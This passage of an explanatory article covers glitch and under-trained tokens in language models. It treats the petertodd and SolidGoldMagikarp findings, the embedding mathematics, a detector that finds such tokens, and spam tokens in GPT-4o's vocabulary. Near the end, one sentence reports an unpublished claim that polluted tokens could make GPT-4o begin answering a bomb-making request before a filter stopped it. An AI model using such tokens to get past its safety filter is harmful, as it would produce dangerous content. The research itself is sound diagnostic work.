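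OpenAI replaced both the weights and the token numbering between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so GPT-4 did not inherit this failure through either. One reader suggested that OpenAI had built both tokenizers with similar methods, and had presumably finished the second before anyone discovered the glitch tokens. If so, the same usernames could have become glitch tokens in both. GPT-4's wrong answers also differ from the "distribute" type because they share several letters with "davidjl". The model may have learned something about the spelling, although three replies are too few to be sure.

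### Headless fragments

Watkins used the word "headless" for fragments of ordinary words that lack the beginning, such as "ertain", "acebook" and "ortunately". He suspected that GPT-3's trouble with them was a separate problem from its trouble with " SolidGoldMagikarp".

Even without a filter, merging makes tokens like "ortunately" rare, because it later absorbs them into longer tokens. "Fortunately", "fortunately" and "unfortunately" all contain "ortunately", so the procedure counted it across all three words and created it early, as token 4,690. It added "fortunately" later, as token 6,668. Both " fortunately" with a leading space and "Fortunately" with a capital came later still. Sun and colleagues call such leftovers "intermediate merge residues", and others call them "scaffold tokens".

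Rumbelow and Watkins had expected the origin of " practition" to remain a mystery, so Lao Mein searched OpenWebText for it and found 13 examples. Most were misspellings such as "practitionner", forms of the rare verb "practitioning", or words that a hyphen or stray space had broken up. Lao Mein also counted how many OpenWebText files contained various fragments and the longer tokens related to them:

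| Fragment | Files | Related longer tokens and their files |
|---|---|---|
| " practition" | 13 | " practitioner" 9,942; " practitioners" 14,646 |
| "ortunately" | 14 | "fortunately" 4,329; " fortunately" 10,768; "Fortunately" 15,667 |
| " volunte" | 34 | " volunteer" 20,037; " volunteers" 20,284 |
| " behavi" | 65 | " behaviour" 20,497; " behavior" 20,609 |

Each file bundles many web pages, so the table understates how common the full words are. " practition" and "ortunately" behaved like glitch tokens in Lao Mein's tests, while most of the other fragments did not. Lao Mein guessed that glitch behavior starts below about 15 occurrences. This is a reasonable first estimate, but it is based on only a handful of tokens, one small model and a copy of its training data.

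The fragment " behavi" puzzled one reader because " behavio" isn't a token, so there seems to be no path from " behavi" to " behavior". But " behavior" (token 4,069) was added before " behavi" (token 6,598), so it wasn't built from that fragment. " behavi" was probably a step towards the British spelling, " behaviour" (token 9,172).

Misspellings can bring a fragment back, which also puzzled Lao Mein. The tokenizer splits " practitionerr" into " practition" and "err" rather than " practitioner" and "r". It applies merges in a fixed order, and "err" (token 8,056) comes before " practitioner" (token 32,110), so it joins the last three letters before it can form the longer word.

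Fragments also occur inside the strange strings. "oreAndOnline" and "InstoreAndOnline" have numbers close to that of "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". When a fragment always has the same neighbour, the pair is exactly as frequent as the fragment, so the procedure soon merges the two. The number of "oreAnd" is further from the others, and Lao Mein found "oreAnd" in other text, such as the programming name "IgnoreAndReturn".

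" SolidGoldMagikarp" comes 1,251 places after "GoldMagikarp" in the vocabulary, so the shorter piece must have had other uses. Lao Mein pointed out that Reddit also prints usernames as "u/SolidGoldMagikarp". The name doesn't follow a space there, so the tokenizer splits it into "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp". When a reader gave text-davinci-003 the name without the space, it answered "solid sectarian". The model evidently handled the common token "Solid" correctly but misread "GoldMagikarp".

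" practition" is also in the vocabularies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Whether a username becomes a token depends on which forums the developers collected, but "practitioner" is common in almost any English text, so the same fragment can appear whenever someone builds a new vocabulary this way.

### " petertodd" and " Leilan"

Some tokens produced themes that neither a missing source nor a leftover fragment would lead anyone to expect. Watkins noticed the first by accident. He had been asking davinci-instruct-beta politely to repeat strings, and he tried adding "immediately!" to the request. For " petertodd", the model spelled out, letter by letter, "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!" None of the other glitch tokens produced anything noteworthy with that prompt, so he concentrated on this one. (His subject was the token, not any person with that name.)

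He then asked davinci-instruct-beta what it could tell him about the token, and its replies were about words such as "nanometre", "neutrino" and "nationalism". Many began with "n", but they had no common theme. But when he asked "So what's the deal with" the token, the model often responded as though he had asked about a tyrant, an antagonist or a nihilist. Most of the poems it wrote about the token were bleak.

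Watkins also asked the model which character in a fictional or religious setting was most closely related to " petertodd", running each prompt 250 times at temperature 0.7. For the Bible, it named Satan, the Devil or Lucifer 101 times. Voldemort led the Harry Potter list with 89 replies, and the Master led the *Doctor Who* list with 151. The tendency to name villains was weaker elsewhere. Sauron narrowly beat Gollum, 78 to 71, and the Hindu answers were divided among Shiva, Vishnu and Brahma. A different model, text-davinci-003, tended to name Data from *Star Trek* and the priest Melchizedek.

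The character results would mean more next to the same tallies for an invented name, because villains may be a common answer whenever a model doesn't recognize a name. Watkins did report such controls for a possible link with artificial intelligence. He compared " petertodd" with " gmaxwell", another glitch token with a Bitcoin connection, and with "petertogg", a made-up name. The table gives the share of text-davinci-003's replies that mentioned AI:

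| Prompt | " petertodd" | " gmaxwell" | "petertogg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say something reassuring about it | about 15% | none | none |
| Cross it with language | about 35% | 6% | about 4% |
| Let it steer human civilization | almost 60% | about 4% | about 4% |

Almost a quarter of the " petertodd" replies to the last prompt also mentioned Ultron, a robot villain from comic books, and none of the control replies did. The wording of the prompts can't explain these differences, because it was the same for all three names. This model associated the token with AI, whatever the reason.

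Watkins noticed " Leilan" partly through " petertodd". When he asked text-davinci-003 2,000 times for a poem about " petertodd", 1,042 of the poems mentioned " Leilan" and only 12 mentioned " petertodd". Most portrayed Leilan as a benevolent moon goddess, though the character in Puzzle & Dragons is a fire dragon who carries flaming swords.

Watkins then had three models complete "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times each:

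| Word or theme | text-davinci-003 | davinci-instruct-beta | davinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddess | 93% | 67% | 43% |
| Motherhood | 66% | 58% | 32% |
| Fertility | 87% | 16% | 8% |
| Mesopotamia | 87% | 1% | 6% |
| Moon | 8% | 10% | 3% |

The word "archetype" already suggests myth, so "goddess" is an unsurprising answer for an unfamiliar feminine name. The mention of Mesopotamia is more informative, because Watkins found that Tell Leilan is the site of an ancient Mesopotamian city in Syria, where people would have worshipped the goddess Ishtar for centuries. The models could have learned the connection from archaeological writing. However, the token begins with a space, while the name in the printed prompt does not. If Watkins ran the prompt exactly as printed, the models would probably have received the name as several ordinary tokens, so their replies would not be about the glitch token.

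### How much Watkins selected

Watkins published large files of unselected replies, so readers could check whether the post's examples were typical. The files typically held 250 replies for each prompt, and included 200 poems from each of two poem prompts. The post mostly quotes striking replies. The most common theme in replies to "This is the tale of petertodd and" was a quest to rule or destroy the world. It appeared in almost 20% of them, which is frequent but less than a reader of the quotations alone would expect.

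Some of Watkins's prompts included text he had selected from earlier replies. He once asked the base model what astronomical object " petertodd" would be, then put two odd lines of the reply, one calling the token a "self-modifying loop", into the next prompt. He called the resulting replies "truly extreme", but the model was now continuing a text that was already strange. In mock interviews, he introduced the token as a "deity" or an arrogant "linguistic entity". He acknowledged that the reply to the second introduction was not very surprising.

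Watkins returned to the two tokens in *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* (2024), this time having chatbots summarize the themes in the models' noisy outputs. One summary described the two figures as complementary, whereas he had seen them opposed in the older GPT-3 models. For " Leilan", GPT-4o found recurring themes "despite the noise and variability". Prompts such as "The archetype ' Leilan' represents" again presuppose that there is an archetype, and a chatbot asked to find themes will usually name some. These summaries are therefore much weaker evidence than the counts with controls.

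### Three readings of the themes

The models may have seen these tokens only in a few narrow contexts and reproduced what they had learned there. There is good evidence for this in GPT-2. A reader used an automatic search to find prompts that did not contain the token " petertodd" but made GPT-2 produce it. The text that followed discussed blockchains and "proof of work", and one continuation included an address at petertodd.org. *An examination of GPT-2's boring yet effective glitch* quotes GPT-2 output full of names from the game Puzzle & Dragons. In GPT-J, after Watkins excluded the glitch tokens that are close to everything, the nearest token to " Leilan" was " Metatron", and both are characters in that game.

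Lao Mein showed the effect by putting odd tokens in the middle of a sentence about the capital of France. The long "ÃÂ" string had little effect on GPT-2's output. The symbol "ⓘ", which Lao Mein associated with geology archives, led to text about mines. The token "ertodd", a fragment of the username, led to text about cryptocurrency in two of the three printed continuations.

Narrow contexts in the training data explain the replies about Bitcoin better than the replies about villains. Watkins found that GPT-J did not share GPT-3's associations with " petertodd". If GPT-3 had learned the villain theme from text about the username, another model trained on web text might show some sign of it, though GPT-J is much smaller and its training data differed. Another reader suggested that the token often comes before cryptographic hashes, long codes that a model can't predict. That might make the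 model's next predictions unusually uncertain, but it wouldn't explain why they were sinister.

Spelling could explain part of the theme. davinci-instruct-beta tended to replace the token with words starting with "n" or "ant", including "nihilist", "antagonist", "antithesis" and "antidemocratic". English words with "anti-" usually express opposition, so a tendency to produce those letters could be mistaken for an association with enemies. Spelling doesn't explain "tyrant" or the associations of text-davinci-003, and nobody tested the idea by comparing other tokens that lead to the same letters.

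The third possible explanation is the wording of the prompts. People ask "what's the deal with" someone who is already notorious, and a demand for an immediate answer sounds like a scene from a thriller. A reader noticed that many of the most quoted lines have the form of Chuck Norris jokes, a long-running internet genre about an invincible man, and thought a few were those jokes with the name changed. The jokes explain the boasts, but the controls rule out the prompts as the full explanation of the AI theme.

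Watkins also noted that davinci portrayed " petertodd" as an anti-hero and text-davinci-003 portrayed it as a hero, and he attributed the change to the later model's training from human feedback. But text-davinci-003 descends from code-davinci-002, not from davinci, so the different base model may explain the reversal instead.

### Tokens never learned and tokens learned from odd contexts

Land and Bartolo's definition covers tokens "nearly or entirely absent" from training, two cases that may produce different failures. If a model never learned a token, the token's vector is arbitrary, so the model's reply need not have any connection with the string, and models trained separately should make different mistakes. Reading " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" seems to be this kind of failure.

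If a model learned a token from a few odd contexts, its replies to that token should contain traces of them. Another model trained on similar text should show some of the same associations, even if it starts from different random values. The Bitcoin replies to " gmaxwell" fit this explanation, as do GPT-2's continuations for " petertodd". Some fragments may fit it too. Almost all appearances of " practition" were damaged or unusual forms of "practitioner", so what little a model learned about the fragment would connect it with the full word. A similar connection could be why ChatGPT completed "bsite" as "website" when asked to repeat it.

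A recurring theme is not enough to tell the two apart, because an arbitrary vector may happen to lie near the vectors for villains or robots. One reader proposed replacing " petertodd" with chosen vectors, including random ones, to see which produced similar stories. That requires access to the model's embeddings, which OpenAI never provided for GPT-3. The models also changed during the research. In early 2023 davinci-instruct-beta answered "?????-?????-" with the same insult every time, but by the end of the year it repeated the string correctly about 97% of the time. OpenAI withdrew all the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, before anyone had established where the " petertodd" themes came from.

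## How training leaves tokens under-trained, and how the weights reveal them

Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect GPT-3's embeddings, but many other developers publish their models' weights. Those weights show fairly directly which tokens are under-trained, because the training update rules leave a recognizable pattern in the embeddings of a token that never appears in the training data. The pattern differs between the input and output embeddings.

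### Input embeddings shrink

Each training step uses a gradient, which measures how a small change in each of the model's numbers would affect the prediction error. In a model with untied embeddings, the input embedding of a token that isn't in the current batch of text doesn't affect the error, so its gradient is exactly zero.

Most training runs also apply weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero to stop them from growing too large. AdamW, a standard procedure for turning gradients into updates, applies the decay separately from the gradient. At step $t$ it multiplies a weight by $1-\eta_t\lambda$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate (the size of the steps) and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. An absent token's input embedding $e$ undergoes no other change, so after $T$ steps its length, or norm, is

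$$\lVert e^{(T)} \rVert = \lVert e^{(0)} \rVert \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-\eta_t\lambda) \approx \lVert e^{(0)} \rVert \, \exp\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\lambda\Big)$$

Suppose an embedding has 4,096 numbers, drawn at random with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its norm is then about $0.02 \times \sqrt{4096} = 1.28$. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the norm by 0.99997. After 100,000 steps, the norm has been multiplied by about $e^{-3}$, which reduces it to about 0.064. The direction stays the same because every number shrinks by the same factor.

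In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on four small models with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, 500 of which never appeared in the training text. In the model with untied embeddings and weight decay, the input embeddings of those 500 tokens shrank to about 41% of their starting norm, matching the formula to five significant digits. They stayed a normal size in the models with tied embeddings or no weight decay.

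The effect is much stronger in full-scale training. The developers of OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with public training text, applied weight decay to all its weights, including the embeddings. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that decaying the embeddings made little difference to performance and was slightly better if anything. Liu and colleagues found 251 tokens in this model whose input embeddings had nearly vanished. None of them occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text, and all but one had norms between $3.23 \times 10^{-12}$ and $3.50 \times 10^{-12}$. These norms correspond to an exponent of about −26 instead of −3, as the formula predicts for a run of about 1.2 million steps. They vary proportionally about as much as the norms of random starting vectors, so these embeddings probably never received a gradient update. Every token that did occur in the sample had a norm of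 at least 0.11.

OLMo 2's developers turned off weight decay for embeddings because, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), it made them so small that gradients in the early layers became too large. Without decay, a token that never appears in the training data keeps its random starting vector at full size. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply decay only to weights that the current batch uses, so the embeddings of absent tokens don't shrink in those models either.

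Weight decay can also change embeddings that developers mean to leave alone. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes an attempt to add tokens for Indian languages to an existing model. The developers set the gradients of the old embeddings to zero, but AdamW kept shrinking them, and they drifted by about 4% over 8,000 steps. The training error looked normal while scores on English tests fell nearly to chance. The developers then saved the old embeddings before each step and restored them afterwards.

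Weight decay may make rare tokens worse as well as easier to spot. Land and Bartolo suspected that the choice of weight decay matters but knew of no systematic study in recent language models. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto and Galanti (2024) trained models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews with different amounts of decay. More decay made the models worse at predicting rare tokens, while the average error hardly changed. This supports the suspicion but doesn't show how much harm ordinary settings do, because they used decay values up to 2.0, twenty times the value in the example above, and decayed more than just the embeddings.

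### Output embeddings drift in a shared direction

An output embedding gets a gradient at every step, whether or not its token appears. As before, token $j$ has the output embedding $v_j$ and the score $v_j \cdot h$, where $h$ is the network's vector for the text so far. If the correct next token is $c$, the error at that position is

$$L = -\log p_c = -\,v_c \cdot h + \log \sum_x \exp(v_x \cdot h)$$

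The derivative of the second term with respect to token $j$'s score is $p_j$, the probability that the model gave the token. The first term contributes −1 if $j$ is the correct token and nothing otherwise. Since the derivative of the score with respect to $v_j$ is $h$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = (p_j - y_j)\,h$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training moves each embedding against its gradient, which gives the pattern that Press and Wolf described: towards $h$ for the correct token, away from it for the rest.

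For a token that is never correct, $y_j$ is always 0. With plain gradient descent, and leaving out decay, its embedding after $T$ steps is

$$v_j^{(T)} = v_j^{(0)} - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_j^{(t)} h^{(t)}$$

All never-correct tokens are pushed along the same vectors $h^{(t)}$. Only the weights $p_j^{(t)}$ differ, and these start out similar because an untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability. In practice, the vectors $h^{(t)}$ have an average direction, so never-correct tokens all move away from it together. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the pushes would largely cancel.

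The embeddings of under-trained tokens become similar once the updates they share outweigh their different starting points. Suppose two tokens start with unrelated random vectors of norm $r$, and training adds the same vector of norm $s$ to both. Their cosine similarity is then about $s^2/(s^2+r^2)$, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. It reaches 0.5 when $s$ equals $r$, and 0.9 when $s$ is three times $r$. Weight decay speeds this up because it shrinks the random part while training keeps renewing the shared part.

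The drift helps the model's predictions because these tokens are never the correct output in training. Land and Bartolo suggest that the network learns a constant component in $h$ that gives all of them very low scores. In related work on ordinary tokens, *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that output embeddings encode a token's probability along a common direction. Tokens that are never the correct output would lie at the low-probability end of that direction.

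A popular account goes further and says that these pushes also drag the whole embedding table away from the origin. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out a gap in it. The probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one token is correct, so the gradients over the whole vocabulary cancel:

$$\sum_j (p_j - y_j)\,h = (1-1)\,h = 0$$

Under plain gradient descent, the updates to different tokens' embeddings would cancel out, leaving the average embedding where it started. Researchers attribute the drift to Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, because it divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. This enlarges the updates of rare tokens, so the updates no longer cancel. In their smallest GPT-2-style model, the average embedding had a norm of 2.14 after training on 20 billion tokens, compared with 0.11 when all tokens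 shared the same scaling.

This helps explain why the center of a tied embedding table such as GPT-2's can lie far from the origin. But it can't explain the offset in GPT-J's input embeddings, which are separate from the output table.

### What the later layers receive

A small input embedding does not necessarily produce a weak signal. Most current networks rescale a vector $x$ before each layer by dividing it by

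$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\lVert x\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, often $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$, that prevents division by zero. Take the embedding that shrank from 1.28 to 0.064. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, rescaling brings it back to about 70% of normal strength. The first layer then receives a strong signal with a random direction, which it processes as if it meant something. An embedding with a norm of $3 \times 10^{-12}$ stays close to zero even after rescaling, so the token is practically blank.

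In a Transformer, the usual design for language models, attention copies information from earlier positions into a blank one. Liu and colleagues explain that the first attention layer brings the vector back to normal size, provided there is earlier text to draw on. The restored vector describes the surrounding text and contains almost nothing about the token itself, so a model should respond to all its blank tokens in much the same way when the rest of the prompt is identical. By contrast, a token whose random vector has only shrunk could still have an arbitrary "meaning" of its own, as " SolidGoldMagikarp" seemed to have for ChatGPT.

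Blank tokens can disrupt the later training of some newer models that use fewer attention layers or none. These models keep a running summary of earlier text and multiply what they read from it by a factor computed from the current token. For a blank token this factor is close to zero, so the vector at that position stays close to zero from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues tracked one such vector in Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, which started with a norm of $6.6 \times 10^{-36}$. The norm was still only 0.0085 when the vector reached the first attention layer, which raised it to 7.1.

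The repeated rescaling enlarges the gradients enormously. When Liu and colleagues trained this model further on Telugu text, some gradients were so large that their squares exceeded the highest number the training software could represent. The software treated the total as infinite, and dividing by it set every gradient for that step to zero, without reporting an error. This happened on about 20% of the steps. The blank embedding received no useful update either, so it could cause the same failure the next time its token appeared. Many of the affected tokens were pieces of Telugu words, so developers trying to teach the model Telugu are the ones who would run into the problem. Limiting the embedding gradients separately from the rest solved the problem.

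In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared how a model processes glitch tokens and normal ones. They asked Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens and classed the 6,425 it failed to repeat as glitch tokens. For these and an equal number of randomly chosen normal tokens, they recorded the model's attention weights and the values from the part of each layer that processes every position separately. Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier position.

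Attention weights were mostly low and smoothly distributed for normal tokens, but irregular for glitch tokens. The other values clustered densely for normal tokens and were widely scattered for glitch tokens. The differences were largest in layers 19 to 31, near the output. Qwen-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct showed similar contrasts. In Qwen, for example, attention weights were mainly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens but concentrated between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens.

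Zhang and colleagues conclude that the disturbance starts small and grows through the network. Their measurements fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a more general explanation. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) reports that changes to input tokens generally have a growing effect in deeper layers, so growth alone is not specific to glitch tokens. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the tokens by whether the model repeated them correctly. Layers near the output help determine the reply, so they would probably differ between successes and failures whatever the cause.

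It is also unclear how many of the 6,425 tokens were under-trained. They make up a fifth of the vocabulary, whereas Land and Bartolo's much stricter test confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what happens inside a model when it fails to repeat a token than of what an untrained embedding does.

### Land and Bartolo's detector

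Land and Bartolo used these traces to build a three-stage detector. The first stage examines the tokenizer without running the model. It converts each token to text and tokenizes that text again. If the result differs from the original token, the token is "unreachable", because ordinary text never produces it. This stage also sets aside tokens that contain only some of a character's bytes, since these can't appear in a prompt as readable text.

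This stage already exposed several mistakes. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens were unreachable, and their embeddings showed they were untrained. Google's Gemma had unreachable tokens for HTML tags, and its developers released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem.

The second stage ranks the remaining tokens by how under-trained they look. In models with untied embeddings, the indicator is the norm of the input embedding, $\lVert E_{\text{in},i} \rVert$, and the smallest values are the most suspicious. Tied models need a different indicator, because their embeddings don't shrink in the same way. For these, Land and Bartolo begin with a set $S$ of tokens that almost certainly never occurred in training, such as placeholders that developers reserve for later use. They average the output embeddings of these tokens:

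$$u = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{k \in S} v_k$$

They then calculate the cosine distance between this average and every token's output embedding:

$$C_j = 1 - \frac{v_j \cdot u}{\lVert v_j \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

A small distance means that the token has drifted in the same direction as the known untrained ones.

In some models, especially Gemma, all the embeddings are very similar, which might hide this signal. Adding the same vector to every output embedding changes every score by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so part of the similarity has no effect on the output. Land and Bartolo tried subtracting the average embedding and removing the direction in which the embeddings varied most. Neither gave consistently better results, so they kept the simpler formula.

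The third stage tests the 2% of tokens that rank as most suspicious. Each token goes into three prompts that should make it very easy to predict:

- A device repeats its input exactly, with nearly twenty identical examples of the token before the model has to continue.
- An assistant explains what a phrase means, after a sample answer that starts by quoting the phrase.
- A text consists of the token repeated over and over.

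The model generates three tokens after each prompt, choosing the most probable one each time. Land and Bartolo record the highest probability that the tested token reaches at any of the three positions, and count the token as confirmed if it stays below 1%. This threshold is strict, since it excludes a token that reaches 2%, even though a model that gives it so low a probability after nearly twenty examples has plainly failed to learn the pattern.

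### Checking the indicators against training data

Because the indicators rest on an argument about training, Land and Bartolo checked them against how often tokens actually occurred. They used OLMo v1.7, an open model with 7 billion parameters, whose developers supplied the token counts. All the indicators correlated strongly with the number of times each token had appeared in the first pass through the training data. The correlation extended over ten orders of magnitude and was not limited to the rarest tokens.

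They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens to see what the 2% shortlist would miss. In the full test, 191 tokens stayed below the 1% threshold. The shortlist of 993 tokens contained 175 of them, so testing 2% of the tokens found about 92% of the confirmed ones. The main table of results gives 178 for the same model, and the difference seems to come from the choice of indicator. Ranking by input norm gives 175 confirmed tokens, while the variants based on output embeddings give 177 to 179.

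A low norm is evidence that a token received little training, but it does not prove that the token causes trouble. Most of the 993 shortlisted tokens passed the prompts, perhaps because the model had learned enough to copy them anyway.

### Counts across the models of 2024

Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they examined, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the counts say nothing directly about current ones. Some fell outside the typical range:

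| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 | 0.03% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Command R | 255,029 | 5,012 | 306 | 0.12% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 49,152 | 968 | 128 | 0.26% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
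| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

The true numbers may be considerably higher for the last two models. In Qwen1.5, 83% of the tested tokens failed, which suggests that suspicious tokens continue well past the 2% cut-off.

The two Gemma models have vocabularies of the same size, but the smaller one has four times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. Command R and Command R+ show the same pattern. Larger models may be better at copying tokens they have hardly seen, or they may have had more training. Either way, the count depends on the model's abilities as well as the mismatch between its vocabulary and training data, so a count for one model can't be applied to another with the same tokenizer.

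Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey shows that vanished input embeddings remain common. They looked for tokens that text can produce and whose input embeddings have a norm below $10^{-6}$. Of 190 model repositories with untied embeddings, 67 contained at least one such token, while none of the 101 with tied embeddings did. Models with tied embeddings can still have under-trained tokens. Gemma 2B is one of them and has one of the highest counts in the table, but the embeddings of its under-trained tokens have a normal size and point in the wrong direction.

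### Where the under-trained tokens came from

The main source of under-trained tokens was a large vocabulary built on different data from the model's training data. Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama 3 both extended the vocabulary that OpenAI had made for GPT-4, and both inherited tokens such as " ForCanBeConverted". Some tokens added when extending a vocabulary were also under-trained. Qwen's additions include Korean characters that are correctly formed but don't occur in normal text. Rakuten 7B, which extends a Mistral model for Japanese, has an under-trained fragment of the name of Waseda University that lacks the first character.

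StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, let Land and Bartolo trace tokens to individual files, because its developers had published the tokenizer's training data. They found three:

- a document that demonstrated the maximum length of variable names in Java with a long run of "Lorem ipsum" text, repeated many times
- a document full of encoded data, which produced tokens such as "BjKPZFq"
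- a source file with solutions for a Wordle game, sorted by dialect, which produced "Ostschwizertütsch" and other tokens for Swiss German.

Byte-pair encoding counts pairs across the whole sample, regardless of how many documents contain them, so a single repetitive file can create a token. If the model's training data omits that file or includes it only once, the token appears almost nowhere else in training. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any one document can contribute to the count.

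Other tokens probably resulted from errors in preparing the text. Yi 9B has tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programs often write a line break as a backslash followed by "n", so some step may have removed the backslash and left the letter attached to the next word. In GPT-2, the tab and carriage return characters look untrained, which suggests that its developers removed them from the training text, although users can still type or paste them.

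StarCoder2 also has no token for one of the byte values that can occur in text, and its tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-document marker. When a user enters a character containing that byte, the model receives a false signal that the text has ended. More training on rare tokens would not fix this, because the fault is in the tokenizer.

### What the detector can miss

For tied models, someone has to supply the untrained reference tokens. Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025), in *MUTANT*, added dummy tokens to the vocabulary before training so they wouldn't have to search for untrained ones. They used the average embedding of these dummies to look for under-trained tokens in two small models with different tokenizers. The model whose tokenizer used its last 10% of entries for multi-word phrases had far fewer suspicious tokens than the model whose tokenizer kept adding pieces of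 words. Developers can use dummy tokens this way only if they add them before training.

The norm indicator for untied models depends on weight decay and on the starting values. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output embeddings instead. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, the norms of under-trained tokens were low enough to be informative, though not close to zero. Developers rarely document exactly how they apply weight decay, so an outsider may not know which case applies.

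The prompts also introduce errors. They test whether a model can write a token, but some tokens serve only as input. The start-of-text marker in AI21's Jamba evidently appeared in training, yet the model gave it a probability of only about $10^{-8}$ when prompted to produce it. A model strongly biased toward English may also translate a foreign word instead of copying it. Conversely, a token can pass because the prompts contain so many examples, yet still cause mistakes in normal use. The detector was designed to pick out the most reliable cases, which is one reason tests of the model's behaviour on simpler requests give larger counts.

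Land and Bartolo studied only models that use byte-pair encoding. They expect different results for Unigram, another way to build a vocabulary, because it doesn't leave the same fragments behind.

The indicators also require the weights, which companies often keep private. For closed models, Land and Bartolo took likely candidates from published tokenizers or related open models. They put the strings in a list of supposed passwords and asked the model to reformat the list without changing them. Mistral's "medium" model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which was consistent with earlier evidence from a leak that the Mistral model was derived from a Llama 2 model. For Anthropic's Claude 2.1, they looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "TrileptonPatTuple" in "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Some of these candidates caused errors in Claude 2.1,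 but none affected the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer.

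## Glitch tokens in GPT-4o, GPT-5 and other deployed models

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, fifteen months after glitch tokens became public knowledge. The model had a new vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, twice the size of GPT-4's, meant mainly to help with languages other than English. Users often pay by the token, so longer tokens make the same text cheaper.

The day after GPT-4o's release, Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, listed the 100 longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three were common in everyday conversation, and the rest were expressions from gambling or pornography. The longest Chinese tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary had been ordinary terms such as "life cycles". Deedy Das, an investor who speaks Hindi and Bengali, checked the longest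 tokens in those languages and found mostly words from the news.

### How much of the Chinese vocabulary is spam

For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a panel of six experts label every GPT-4o token with more than two Chinese characters. The panel marked 773 of them (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 related to gambling and 219 to adult content. The other 95 include phrases such as "watch online", which respectable sites also use, so a more reliable figure is the 41% of labelled tokens related to gambling or adult content.

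The conference version that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2025 gives a lower figure, 23%, in its abstract and mentions more than 3,500 long Chinese tokens in its introduction. But its table has the same 773 tokens and 46.6%, which implies a total of about 1,660.

Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to label tokens in other companies' vocabularies using search results. They found 48 polluted tokens in Alibaba's Qwen models (1% of the long Chinese tokens), 17 in DeepSeek-V3 (0.17%) and none in GPT-4's vocabulary. OpenAI reused the GPT-4o vocabulary in o1, o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so all these models have the same spam tokens.

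To see what the models made of the tokens, Zhang and colleagues asked them to explain or repeat each one. DeepSeek-V3 graded the explanations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Explains ordinary tokens | Explains polluted tokens | Repeats ordinary tokens | Repeats polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
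| GPT-4.5 preview | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o3-mini | 89.0 | 30.7 | 89.6 | 33.1 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo is a useful control because its older vocabulary splits the same phrases into several shorter tokens. It repeated all of them, but its explanations were somewhat worse for the spam, so some of these phrases are hard to explain however they are tokenized. This difficulty accounts for perhaps 14 of the 44 points that GPT-4o lost.

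There is much less evidence that the tokens are dangerous. Zhengyang Geng, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review that putting them in a prompt could make GPT-4o start answering a request for bomb-making instructions before a separate filter blocked the reply. Geng did not publish the tests.

### Careless cleaning or deliberate use

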